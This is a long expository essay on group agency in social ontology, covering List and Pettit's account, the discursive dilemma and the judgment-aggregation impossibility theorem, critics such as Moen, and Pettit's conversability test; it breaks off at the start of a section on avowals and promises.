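# Group Agency: Whether Corporations and Research Collectives Are Agents

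## What it means to call a group an agent

Group agency is the capacity of an organised group of people to hold beliefs and goals as a group and to act on them. Philosophers who think that groups have this capacity usually cite corporations, courts, universities, churches, political parties and states as examples. Others think that only the people inside these bodies believe, want or do anything. The question belongs to social ontology, the branch of philosophy that examines the existence and structures of social reality (Shussett, *Group Agency*, 2024). It also matters outside philosophy. Economists model firms as single actors, international relations scholars treat states the same way, and courts hold companies to their contracts.

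A newspaper might report that a carmaker wants to sell in India, knew its brakes were faulty, and has promised a recall. Taken literally, these claims are about the company, but they could be shorthand for facts about people. On that reading, which List (2021) rejects in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" would just mean that its managers, board members or shareholders intend this. The reading is hard to apply, though it seems intuitive, because managers, directors and shareholders can want different things, and the engineer who measured the brakes may have left before anyone promised a recall.

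### Three conditions and a robot

Much of the present debate starts from or argues with *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by Christian List and Philip Pettit. They first define an agent in general as a system that has representations of how things are, has goals for how things should be, and can act on its surroundings to reach those goals in light of its representations. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen.

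*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) retells the example of a robot whose single goal is to keep the objects on a table top upright. Its receptors scan the table continually. When a bottle lies on its side, the robot rolls towards it, grasps it and lifts it, adjusting to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. The inner state that registers a fallen bottle near the left edge is a representation, and the standing disposition to get everything upright is a goal. The robot moves its wheels and gripper as the representation and goal require. It can go wrong in two separate ways. In odd lighting it may misjudge how the bottle lies, which is a failure of representation, or it may see the bottle correctly but knock it to the floor, which is a failure of action.

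Pettit requires more of an agent than the reliable pursuit of one result. A sunflower follows the sun all day, but it copes with almost no variation except the angle of the light, so he thinks it implausible to count the sunflower as an agent. But in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), List accepts that a thermostat might pass as a trivial case of an agent and sees no reason to worry about it. Neither philosopher specifies how much variation an agent must cope with, but this hardly matters for corporations, since any functioning company copes with far more than a sunflower does.

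Outward behaviour alone does not make the robot an agent. Suppose that a technician in the next room watches the table through a camera and steers the robot by radio. The bottles still end up standing, but it is the technician who sees them, wants them upright and works out how to grip them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Shared Agency* argues that once someone else's attitudes turn out to explain everything an apparent subject does, we no longer have a reason to credit that subject with a mind. Some companies may not be agents for the same reason. If a sole owner dictates everything a firm does, the agent is the owner, who uses the firm as an instrument.

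A lookup table fails differently. Imagine that engineers have listed in advance every reading the receptors could deliver and have written a motor command beside each one. This machine, too, sets bottles upright, but it only matches readings to entries. Nothing in it keeps track of the bottle, changes as the bottle rolls, and combines with a goal to produce a movement. The engineers did all of that beforehand, entry by entry. One way to see the difference is to change the goal, so that the bottles should now lie flat: in the robot one state has to change, in the table every entry does. Pettit's requirement is that inputs change the agent's state and that the changed state then shapes what the agent does, and the table has no such state. (Anyone who judges agency purely by behaviour will find this case awkward, since the robot and the table do the same things.)

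List defines beliefs and goals by their function, so it doesn't matter what they are made of. A belief is any state whose function is to represent the system's surroundings, and a goal is any state whose function is to specify a target. These are states of circuits in a robot and arrangements of people and procedures in an organisation, where committees or boards typically produce them. The carmaker's belief that its brakes are faulty might be a finding that its safety committee has adopted and that other departments now work from. Its goal might be a policy of keeping accidents below some rate, and the belief and goal together produce the recall.

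### Crowds, joint action, group agents and legal persons

Most collections of people are not agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people in a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, each acting independently. If the same people made the same movements as a dance company performing in the park, they would be doing something together, although an observer would see no difference. Searle locates the difference in their intentions, because each dancer runs as part of what "we" are doing.

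The dancers are engaged in joint action, which is not the same as group agency. List argues that when workers go on strike or villagers cooperate on some public good, the agents are the individual workers and villagers, even if they share intentions and bring about one effect. Pettit gives the example of strangers on a beach who see a child in difficulty in the water. None of them can manage the rescue alone, so they form a human chain and save the child. We can guess what they would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff instead, but nothing about how the group is organised determines it. A corporation, a church or a club has what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans", meaning procedures that fix, at least roughly, how it would respond to new situations. Those procedures also outlast the people who follow them. The beach group ends when its members go home,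 whereas a company can replace its whole staff over thirty years and remain the same company.

People who act jointly are each committed, to some degree, to what they are doing together, but a group agent can also have members who are not committed to its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose work the United States funds in order to win the space race. The student does the research, teaches undergraduates and hopes to pay a mortgage, but does not care about the space race. If the United States is an agent, this student helps to achieve its goal without sharing it.

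The philosopher Margaret Gilbert draws the line in a different place from List and Pettit. She holds that even two people out for a walk together create a "plural subject" that intends to walk. List replies that she posits more subjects than necessary, because social scientists can already explain such coordination by what each person believes about the others.

The law treats the carmaker as a person, but this doesn't settle whether it is an agent, because legal personhood is a status rather than a way of being organised. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes legal personhood as a formal device by which the law makes an entity capable of bearing rights and duties. A corporation has this status, so it can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. But a newborn child, who cannot make contracts, also has it, and so does a shell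 company that has only a registration number and a bank account. A club, on the other hand, may have officers, aims and settled ways of making decisions long before anyone registers it.

### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

Talk of what groups think is ambiguous in a related way. List separates three things that a speaker might mean by a collective attitude.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of what individuals think, under some rule such as majority or average. List's example, from 2014, is that the current generation of teenagers likes Facebook. The teenagers need not know one another or think of themselves as a group, and the summary may exist only in a pollster's spreadsheet. The summary also depends on the rule, because a majority and a two-thirds threshold can give different answers from the same poll.

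An attitude is common when every member of a group holds it and also believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. A banknote, for example, has value because people believe it does and believe that others believe it too. A currency that loses this backing typically loses its value. But the people who use a currency do not form an agent.

A corporate attitude is one that the group holds as an agent and that guides what the group does. List's example is a state that acts on beliefs its intelligence services have formed about matters most citizens have never considered. A poll of the citizens would not reveal these beliefs, and they are not common knowledge. Only attributing this kind of attitude commits the speaker to the view that the group is an agent. "The company knows about the brakes" could be true in the aggregate sense because most employees have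 heard the rumour, even if the company as an organisation holds no such belief and keeps shipping cars.

How corporate attitudes depend on the members is a delicate point, and philosophers use the term supervenience for it. A group's attitudes supervene on its members if the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something about the members differs. Everyone in List and Pettit's camp accepts this much; they do not believe in a group spirit that floats free of people. The question is how fine-grained the dependence is. Write G(p) for the group's attitude to a proposition p, and A₁(p), …, Aₙ(p) for the attitudes of its n members to the same proposition. For aggregate attitudes,

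G(p) = f(A₁(p), …, Aₙ(p)),

where f is the chosen rule, so that nothing matters to the group's view of p except the members' views of p. In *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit argue that a rational group's judgments cannot in general work like this. Majority votes on connected questions can give an inconsistent set of answers although every voter is consistent (the discursive dilemma), and a group that acts on its judgments has to keep them consistent. The dependence must instead take the form

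G(p) = F(A₁, …, Aₙ),

where each Aᵢ is a member's whole set of judgments across many propositions. Two boards whose members hold exactly the same opinions about a recall can therefore reach different decisions on it, because their members differ on the underlying questions from which the board derives its decision. List adds that members also contribute things other than opinions, such as work on one part of a plan, and compares the whole relation to the one between a mind and a brain on the view that mental states depend entirely on neurons without matching them one to one.

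So knowing what each member thinks about p does not generally reveal what the group thinks about p. This does not show that the group has a mind in any richer sense, and critics of List and Pettit accept the mathematics but not the inference from a complicated function to a new agent.

### Tools

A tool, such as a calculator, returns outputs on request and pursues no goal of its own. Tools can contain very good representations (a navigation device holds a more accurate map than its driver does), but they lack goals, the second of List and Pettit's conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes tools from agents by the kind of request each can take on. A tool carries out an instruction, such as sending an email or translating a text, while an agent pursues an outcome, such as higher customer satisfaction, and has to find the steps itself.

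Having a goal also takes some memory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system that prefers one outcome to its opposite needs a persistent state to keep track of that preference. By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, although developers typically make it so with further training. Whether a system is goal-directed therefore doesn't depend only on what type of machine it is, since the same network can become goal-directed over time. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) reports that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted and relies instead on a loose set of characteristics, including long-term planning and acting with little human mediation.

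### Consciousness, responsibility and rights

The three conditions are deliberately minimal. List stresses that they do not require consciousness or first-person experience, and that they are purely descriptive, with no bearing on how anyone ought to treat the system. Cats satisfy them, but nobody holds cats legally responsible for what they do. Moral responsibility requires more, in particular the capacity to reason about what one ought to do. List argues from further premises that corporations might qualify as responsible agents and as holders of limited rights, but Fourie counts the moral agency of such bodies among the contested cases, even though their legal agency is well established. One can accept that the carmaker literally wants to sell in India and still deny that it can suffer, deserve blame or claim a right to free speech.

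### Three answers

List and Pettit hold that the carmaker itself can want, know and promise, because some groups are agents in their own right. List argues that economists and political scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If we cannot explain something without assuming that a property exists, we have provisional reason to think the property is real, which is also why we believe in gravity. The argument fails if facts about the members explain the group's behaviour equally well, and List grants that the burden of proof lies with whoever says that a particular group is an agent.

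A simpler answer is that a group is an agent if treating it as one successfully predicts its behaviour. This approach comes from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give it a mathematical form in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, but say they do not claim to capture everything in the philosophical concept of agency. List also relies on Dennett's test, so the two answers are similar. They differ on cases like the lookup table, where the prediction succeeds even though the system lacks the right inner workings.

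Individualists answer that only the members are agents. In Fourie's summary, Manuel Velasquez argues that actions always originate in people, because intentions literally reside in conscious minds, which only people have. A corporation has intentions in an "as-if" sense at most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk Ludwig reaches a similar conclusion by analysing grammar. On his reading, "we painted the house" describes one event of which several people were the agents, rather than naming a collective painter.

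Which of these answers people accept affects how they deal with groups. If faulty brakes kill someone, a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge the company or look for a culpable engineer, and whether a company can have known something that no employee had pieced together. Readers of a physics paper with three thousand names may wonder who, if anyone, believes the result. Writers on artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, disagree over whether corporations are an early example to learn from. The answer also matters for reform, because a new chief executive may change very little if a company's goals lie in its procedures.

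## List and Pettit: how a group can hold judgments its members do not

Before List and Pettit, the best-known case for corporate agency was the philosopher Peter French's 1979 article *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which turns the acts of individuals into acts of the company. The structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which post and who answers to whom, and a set of recognition rules, usually part of company policy, which determine which decisions count as the company's own. If seven directors raise their hands at a board meeting, the company has decided to build a factory, but the same vote over dinner would not be a company decision.

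French imagined three executives who must decide whether Gulf Oil will join a uranium cartel. Junior staff have prepared reports on the likely profits, but each executive may also have a private motive, such as a bribe or the hope of promotion. French held that even if private motives decided the vote, Gulf Oil joined for a reason of its own, as long as the decision followed proper procedure and fitted established policy.

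This explains how a show of hands can also be described as something the company did, but it doesn't show that anybody needs the second description. A sceptic can reply that three people with authority over Gulf Oil's money voted to join a cartel, and that "Gulf Oil joined" is a shorter way of saying so. List and Pettit found cases that are harder to translate into statements about individuals, because the group reaches a conclusion that most or even all of its members reject.

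### The discursive dilemma

The simplest case comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, and List and Pettit (2002) use it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* to introduce a more general result. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

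| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of the judges has made a mistake in logic, but a court that followed the majority on every question would hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. Kornhauser and Sager were interested in the court's choice between counting the votes on liability, and so finding for the defendant, and counting the votes on the two premises, and so finding against the defendant. List and Pettit conclude more broadly that majority voting can give a group an irrational set of judgments even if every member's own set is rational.

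The trouble arises because the majorities consist of different people. Judges 1 and 3 accept the contract, judges 2 and 3 accept the breach, judges 1 and 2 reject liability, and nobody belongs to all three majorities. Any two majorities share at least one member, so a group cannot accept two directly conflicting propositions by majority unless some member accepts both, but three majorities need not have anyone in common. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, states that majority voting can produce an inconsistency exactly when the propositions up for decision include three or more that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were dropped. This can happen without a legal rule. For example, a government could have majorities for "we can afford a deficit" and for "if we can afford a deficit, we should spend more on education", and also a majority against spending more on education.

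In the court example, at least one judge agrees with the verdict that follows from the premises. List and Pettit also give an example in which no member agrees with the conclusion that follows. The workers at an employee-owned company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice is right if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

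| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Forgo the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each premise wins by two votes to one, but all three workers reject the conclusion. If the company reasons from these premises, it will give up the pay rise even though none of its members thinks it should.

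Voting on connected questions at separate meetings does not avoid the problem. Suppose a political party votes by majority to cut taxes in January and to raise defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If it is unwilling to borrow, its earlier decisions commit it to those cuts, whatever its members now think. List and Pettit expect any group that pursues a purpose over time to accumulate decisions that constrain later ones in this way.

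### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps majority voting is simply a poor rule, and a cleverer one would do better. List and Pettit proved that no rule can, if it is to keep a few attractive features of majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people and an agenda, meaning the set of propositions on which the group has to judge. The agenda contains at least two distinct atomic propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and "not (P and Q)", and for every proposition on it the agenda also includes the negation. Each member accepts some of these propositions. The theorem assumes that each member's set of accepted propositions is

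- complete, so that for every proposition on the agenda it contains either the proposition or its negation;
- consistent, so that it never contains both;
- deductively closed, so that it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows logically from others in the set.

Consistency in this sense is weak. The set "P", "if P then Q", "not Q" satisfies it, because no proposition in the set is the negation of another. Adding deductive closure rules out such sets, since anyone who accepts the first two propositions must also accept Q, which contradicts "not Q".

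An aggregation function takes each member's set of judgments and returns one set for the group. List and Pettit impose three conditions on it.

- Universal domain: the function accepts every logically possible combination of members' sets, provided each set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members exchange their sets of judgments among themselves.
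- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

According to the theorem, no aggregation function satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity while always returning group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

In the proof, systematicity means that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept it. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who those members are, only how many there are. So if two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group must accept both or reject both.

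In a group of three, Ann accepts P and Q, and therefore "P and Q". Ben accepts P but not Q, and Cara accepts Q but not P, so both accept "not (P and Q)". P, Q, and "not (P and Q)" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none.

The group must accept either all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure adds "P and Q", so the group accepts both "P and Q" and its negation. If it accepts none, it has not accepted "not (P and Q)", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which contradicts its accepting none of the three.

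We can extend the argument to larger odd-numbered groups by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the propositions we counted, so those propositions remain tied. In an even-numbered group, if half the members accept "P and Q" and the other half accept its negation, the group must accept both propositions or neither.

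The proof holds however many votes a proposition needs. It covers two-thirds rules, unanimity, and even a rule under which the smaller side wins.

In a companion article with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare the theorem with older results on voting. Kenneth May had shown in 1952 that, for a single choice between two alternatives, majority voting is the only procedure that meets a short list of attractive conditions. With more alternatives, majority preferences can form a cycle. If one voter prefers x to y to z, another y to z to x, and a third z to x to y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is Condorcet's paradox. Kenneth Arrow's theorem generalises that problem to other ways of combining preferences. The discursive dilemma arises when there are more questions rather than more alternatives, and List and Pettit show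 that neither Arrow's theorem nor their own is a straightforward corollary of the other. The difference matters for group agency because an agent needs consistent beliefs as well as consistent preferences.

### Ways out and what they cost

Many groups do manage to hold consistent views, so they must be giving something up.

The members' opinions might happen to fit together, so that the group avoids the problematic combinations of opinions that universal domain includes. Suppose the members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's judgments match hers and are consistent if hers are. Discussion might bring members into such a line, but no group can count on it. The philosopher Lars Moen, a critic of the theory, reports that List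 and Pettit see no good reason to expect it even in expert panels (*Eliminating Group Agency*, 2021, which discusses their 2011 book at length).

Groups can also drop anonymity and let one person decide. List and Pettit mention milder arrangements, such as directors who step in only when the votes conflict and whom shareholders can overrule. But List explains that Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved that dictatorship is the only option for a group that drops anonymity and keeps the other conditions. Giving some members more votes than others, as when shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, can therefore still produce contradictory group judgments, unless one member has enough votes to decide every issue. Dictatorship is undemocratic, and it also wastes what the other members know.

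The group can instead decline to answer some questions, which means giving up completeness. If it accepts a proposition only when more than two-thirds of members do, the court's inconsistency cannot occur. Fewer than a third of members then reject each accepted proposition, so for any three accepted propositions, at least one member accepts all three. Because that member is consistent, the three propositions are consistent too. In general, the threshold must exceed (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that conflict only when taken all together. In the pay example, k is four, so more than three-quarters must agree, which among three workers means all of them. As a group, they would unanimously reject the pay sacrifice but take no view on the danger, the guard or the loss.

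List thinks this may suit bodies with a consensual culture, such as the UN Security Council, but small minorities can block almost anything. P and Q may also each get a supermajority while "P and Q" does not. If the group insists on deductive closure while leaving other questions open, and keeps the remaining conditions, then for many agendas the only rules left are oligarchies, under which the group accepts exactly what every member of some fixed inner circle accepts.

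A group could, in principle, hold contradictory judgments or fail to accept what follows from its judgments. List and Pettit reject both options because such judgments could hardly guide action.

That leaves systematicity, and the most practical solutions come from relaxing it. Under the premise-based procedure, members vote only on the premises and the group accepts whatever follows. The court finds the defendant liable and the workers buy their guard. The results are always consistent if the premises are logically independent, and complete if the premises also settle every other question on the agenda. The obvious drawback is that a majority, or everybody, may reject the conclusion. A less obvious one is that members have to agree on what the premises are. One worker may start from the danger and the guard and conclude that the sacrifice is right. Another may be sure that the sacrifice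 is wrong and infer, just as validly, that one of the premises must be false.

List describes two relatives of this procedure. In a sequential procedure, the group takes questions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each unless that would contradict its earlier decisions. The order then affects the outcome, so whoever sets the agenda has power over it. A distance-based rule gives all questions equal priority and selects the consistent set of answers that involves the fewest disagreements with members, totalled across all members and questions. In the workers' case, accepting all three premises and forgoing the rise would involve six disagreements, two with each worker. Adopting any one worker's complete set of answers would involve only four. The three workers' sets tie, which leaves the premises unsettled, but all three reject the sacrifice. The same people with the same opinions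 can therefore reach opposite decisions under different rules.

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit also consider dividing the premises among subgroups. At the carmaker from the previous section, engineers might judge whether the brakes are faulty, lawyers whether the fault triggers a duty to recall, and accountants whether the firm can pay. The company then combines their answers. This makes good use of expertise, but it gives up anonymity as well as systematicity, because an accountant's opinion about brakes no longer counts. A mistake in one department can also affect the conclusion without anyone else being in a position to notice. Perhaps no one in the firm has considered all the premises, let alone accepted them.

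In the last method, members take a straw vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against what the group has already accepted. If there is a conflict, they discuss which judgment to give up, with no fixed order of priority, and vote again. The three workers would see that they were about to commit themselves to a sacrifice none of them wants. They might decide that the danger was less serious than they had thought, or accept the sacrifice. This method is flexible and probably close to how sensible committees behave, but it takes time and the discussion may not end in agreement.

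### A new agent or an unusual voting rule?

List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, and their account of group agency builds on that choice. A group that acts on its judgments has to keep them reasonably consistent, and it must sometimes overrule its members on a particular question to do so without a dictator or constant deadlock. According to *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit's key claim is that certain kinds of groups come under overwhelming pressure to put the rationality of their judgments first. When they do, the members' views on a question no longer determine the group's view on it.

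The group's view still depends on its members, but holistically, as it did for the two boards in the previous section whose members held the same opinions about a recall. Three workers at another company might all think that the guard is effective and the loss is bearable, but that the danger is trivial. Like the workers in the table, they would unanimously reject the sacrifice, but under the premise-based procedure only the workers in the table would end up making it. The same opinions can also lead to different decisions under different procedures, so the facts about members on which the group's attitudes supervene must include the procedure they follow as well as their opinions about danger and pay.

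Judgments that no member holds do not by themselves show that there is an additional agent who holds them. Suppose a pollster puts the questions about danger, guard and pay to three strangers in different cities and applies the premise-based procedure to their replies. The resulting set of judgments is consistent, no respondent holds it, and it depends holistically on their opinions. Yet there is no group agent, because nobody acts on the result and the strangers don't form an organisation. The theorem concerns functions from sets of judgments to sets of judgments, and it doesn't require anyone to act on them.

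A group agent does not have to overrule its members. If a board's directors could always be ordered along a single spectrum of opinion, their majority votes would be consistent, and the board could gather information, adopt goals and act on them for decades. Its judgments would match those of whichever director was in the middle, yet it might meet all three of List and Pettit's conditions for agency. Whether a group is an agent therefore depends on whether it represents its situation and acts on its goals accordingly, not on whether it faces the discursive dilemma. I think the dilemma does show convincingly that, when a group agent faces connected questions, we cannot generally infer its beliefs from a majority vote of its members.

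*Group Agency*, the 2011 book, defends what its critics call non-redundant realism, the view that facts about group agents do not readily reduce to facts about individuals and that we cannot predict what a group agent will do from facts about its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that we can still derive a group's beliefs from its members' attitudes, even though the group must often believe what few of them believe and its belief in one proposition may depend on their attitudes to others. Anyone who knows the procedure and the nine answers about the premises in the workers' table can work out the company's decision in a few seconds. The calculation would be hopeless for a carmaker with a hundred thousand employees and decades of past decisions, but the obstacle would be complexity, which a large crowd can also have.

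Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, also rejects the step from aggregation to irreducible agency. In his reconstruction, the argument relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes must determine a group's intentions. For example, someone who thinks that a group intends only what most of its members intend will deny that the workers' company intends to forgo the pay rise, and will say instead that the workers have bound themselves to a rule with an unwelcome result.

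Moen raises a different objection, about how members will vote once they understand the procedure. A committee of three must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure, which requires being both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member accepts both premises. Another, Boris, thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, and the third thinks the reverse. If everyone votes honestly on the premises, the candidate gets tenure even though two of the three members oppose it. Boris can foresee this, and if he cares mainly about the outcome, he will vote that the candidate is a poor researcher, which defeats both that premise and the application.

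The same thing happens under other rules. If members care mainly about the outcome, they can secure a refusal whether the committee uses the premise-based, conclusion-based or distance-based procedure. If they care mainly about the reasons, they can secure tenure under all three. Moen concludes that the members' preferences determine the result, and that the procedure, which was supposed to give the group a mind of its own, makes no difference. He thinks the straw-vote method does no better, because he regards the discussion as bargaining among individuals, whereas List and Pettit describe it as a group reflecting on its own attitudes.

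Strategic voting can even leave a group with a belief that all its members know is false. In another of Moen's examples, everyone in a political party believes that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, but two of its three members oppose policies to reduce them. To make sure the party has no grounds for such policies, both vote against every premise, including the one about warming. Moen argues that we can't make sense of this if we look only at the party, since the evidence was clear and nothing in its surroundings was deceptive. This argument seems too quick, because people also deny obvious facts when accepting them would commit them to something they dislike, and nobody concludes that they aren't agents.

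His argument about control is stronger, but it depends on what members know and want. In the tenure case he assumes that they know how many votes each proposition will get. An engineer who reports on the brakes may not know what the lawyers and accountants will say, and may only want the report to be right. When members know the numbers and care about the outcome, List and Pettit have no general remedy. Franz Dietrich and List have proved that, on connected questions, any voting rule that fully prevents manipulation and meets other reasonable conditions is a dictatorship. The 2011 book suggests fostering an ethos in which colleagues approve of honest voting, but Moen points out that they would need to know one another's real opinions, and that a majority who like the result of strategic voting are unlikely to disapprove of it.

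So a committee of well-informed schemers may be just its members using an unusual voting rule. A large organisation that divides its questions among departments, keeps a record and acts on the combined result is a better candidate for an agent, because of how it is organised rather than because of the theorem. Pettit later argued that members must also let themselves be guided by a voice that speaks for the group, which lets the group make and keep commitments.

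### Is group agency indispensable to social science?

The argument from social science that the previous section mentioned does not depend on the discursive dilemma. List sets it out in two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised groups without ascribing agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.

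It follows that we have a provisional justification for assuming that these groups really are agents.

The first premise is partly a claim about what social scientists do. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' standard model of a rational actor better than any human does. Scholars of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. Members may disagree bitterly about their organisation's direction, but List does not count this against its agency so long as outside observers still need to treat it as an agent to explain its overall behaviour.

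These examples show that the ascription is useful, but the premise requires more than that. For some purposes, economists also have to study firms as arrangements among owners, managers and workers with different interests. If Moen is right about the tenure committee's decision, nobody could explain it without knowing what Boris was doing. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory of how people come to act as one with a rival, the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how individuals synchronise their intentions. Individualists would add that members do all the reasoning.

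The best reply is that group-level explanations are more robust. Suppose a carmaker has recalled cars under five chief executives whenever its safety committee found a serious fault. A list of this year's votes explains this year's recall, but we can't infer from it that last year's board would have done the same, or that next year's will. We can infer this from the company's policy. The individualist can answer that the policy survives because each new manager learns and follows it. The disagreement is then about whether "the company's policy" names anything beyond those managers' habits.

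As for the second premise, List calls the justification provisional because scientific theories may change and because there may be special reasons to doubt them. One such reason would be that social scientists are using a fiction. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is a fiction of this kind. Macroeconomists, for instance, often explain a country's saving by the choices of one "representative household" that they know does not exist, and they give it beliefs about the future and preferences over consumption.

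List could say that the representative household is merely convenient, since economists can also build models with millions of different households. That is a fair answer, but it raises the standard for his first premise. If "indispensable" means only that a model would be clumsy without the assumption, then fictions can be indispensable too, and the second premise is false. The second premise is plausible if the word means that no adequate explanation could do without the assumption, but the first premise then requires showing that no account of managers, owners and procedures could ever replace talk of the firm. List's examples don't show this, though they do give us a good reason to start by treating firms and states as agents, and to ask for a better explanation from anyone who wants to stop.

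### What kind of company makes a good agent

Kwok and Li (2026), in *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure*, ask what makes a company a good agent, supposing it can be one at all. They argue that List and Pettit's own theory favours egalitarian structures. They start from the theory's three standards for an organisation's design. The design should help the group form accurate judgments (epistemic quality), give members reasons to do what it requires of them (incentive compatibility), and ensure that members have an appropriate degree of control. Kwok and Li combine these standards with findings from sociology and organisational studies, and conclude that the link between good corporate agents and egalitarian structures is more than contingent.

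The idea is attractive partly because, as the discussion of dictatorship above suggests, a company whose chief executive decides everything loses what its other members know and gives them less reason to report bad news. But the procedures that use knowledge best do not always treat members equally. When the carmaker leaves the brakes to its engineers, it gives up anonymity because their judgments on brakes are worth more. An egalitarian firm can accept this if everyone has a fair say over who decides what. How much more equality a good corporate agent needs depends on how people behave under different kinds of management, so "non-contingent" seems a strong word for the connection. The argument also concerns good agents, and a rigidly hierarchical company could still satisfy List and Pettit's three conditions for being an agent at all.

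## Pettit's later test: whether a group can speak for itself and keep its word

List and Pettit's three conditions define an agent, but they don't tell an outsider how to check whether a particular group meets them. Board minutes may be secret, and an employee carries out every action we can see a carmaker take, often for his or her own reasons. Pettit argued in a 2014 essay, *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, that we can recognise a group agent only through its dealings with persons. We can work out the table-top robot's goal by watching it for long enough, but we have to ask a carmaker what it intends, rely on the answer, and complain if it does something else. Pettit calls a group conversable if it can take part in such exchanges, or is "capable of being reached and engaged in speech" (quoted in Leo Townsend's *Groups with minds of their own making*).

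### Why watching is not enough

An agent's behaviour has to follow a pattern that survives change, and Pettit distinguishes changes inside the group from changes in its situation. A pattern is internally robust if it persists when members leave, join or change their minds. An example would be a carmaker that goes on recalling faulty cars after its whole safety committee has retired. A pattern is situationally robust if the group reaches the same end by other means when circumstances change. The carmaker might write to owners whose addresses it has, for example, and reach the others through garages.

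Pettit gives the example of a traffic jam that blocks an ambulance. The drivers together hold up the ambulance, but nobody would infer that they form an agent with that goal, since each just wants to get home. The jam has some internal robustness, because new cars join at the back as others leave at the front. But if the ambulance turns into a side street, the jam does not follow it.

A market is harder to rule out as an agent, because its pattern can be robust in both ways. The city still has bread every morning when bakers retire and others open shops, or when a harvest fails in one region and millers buy grain from another. The private aims of farmers, millers, bakers and customers already explain this supply, so we don't credit the market with the goal of feeding the city, though an observer who looked only at the bread might.

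Pettit uses such cases to pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks a human group could be an agent without being conversable. Suppose a group's conduct is robust in both ways. If the members' private aims explain it, the group is like the market and is not an agent. If they don't, something else must lead the members, including newcomers, to adjust what they do to a common purpose. Pettit argues that this could only be the members' commitment to living up to words spoken in the group's name. If the jam did follow the ambulance from street to street, with fresh drivers taking over as others went home, we would suspect that someone was giving instructions over the radio and that the drivers had agreed to follow them. A group organised like that could also tell outsiders what it intends and answer for what it says, so either way, no human group agent lacks the capacity to speak.

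The first half of the dilemma does not rule out companies just because most of their employees, such as those at a carmaker, work for the money. A wage explains only why an engineer does what the carmaker requires. We have to know what the carmaker has decided to predict whether she will test brakes or door handles on Monday. By contrast, a baker's private aims and the prices he faces explain both why he bakes and how much. In his 2023 paper, Pettit accepts that members may follow instructions just to earn a wage, as long as they foresee that doing so contributes to what the group does.

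The second half is less secure because it assumes that nothing else could explain the pattern, and social norms are an obvious alternative. Suppose the fishermen of a village leave the spawning grounds alone every spring, although each would gain by fishing there, because they grew up with the rule and think it right. Newcomers learn the rule and the stock survives, yet nobody speaks for the village. Pettit could reply that this pattern is too narrow for agency. If the fish moved to another bay, the old rule would not settle what the village should do, and the fishermen would have to find some way of deciding together. This is a good reply for large changes, but a rich enough set of customs might let the village handle many smaller ones without the voice that Pettit thinks a group needs.

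### Reports, avowals and promises

Suppose Maria tells a colleague that she wants to leave her job, and then turns down a better one. If the colleague complains of being misled, Maria can say that she misread her own mind and never wanted to leave, or that she wanted to leave but has since changed her mind. Pettit distinguishes ways of communicating an attitude by which of these two excuses the speaker gives up.

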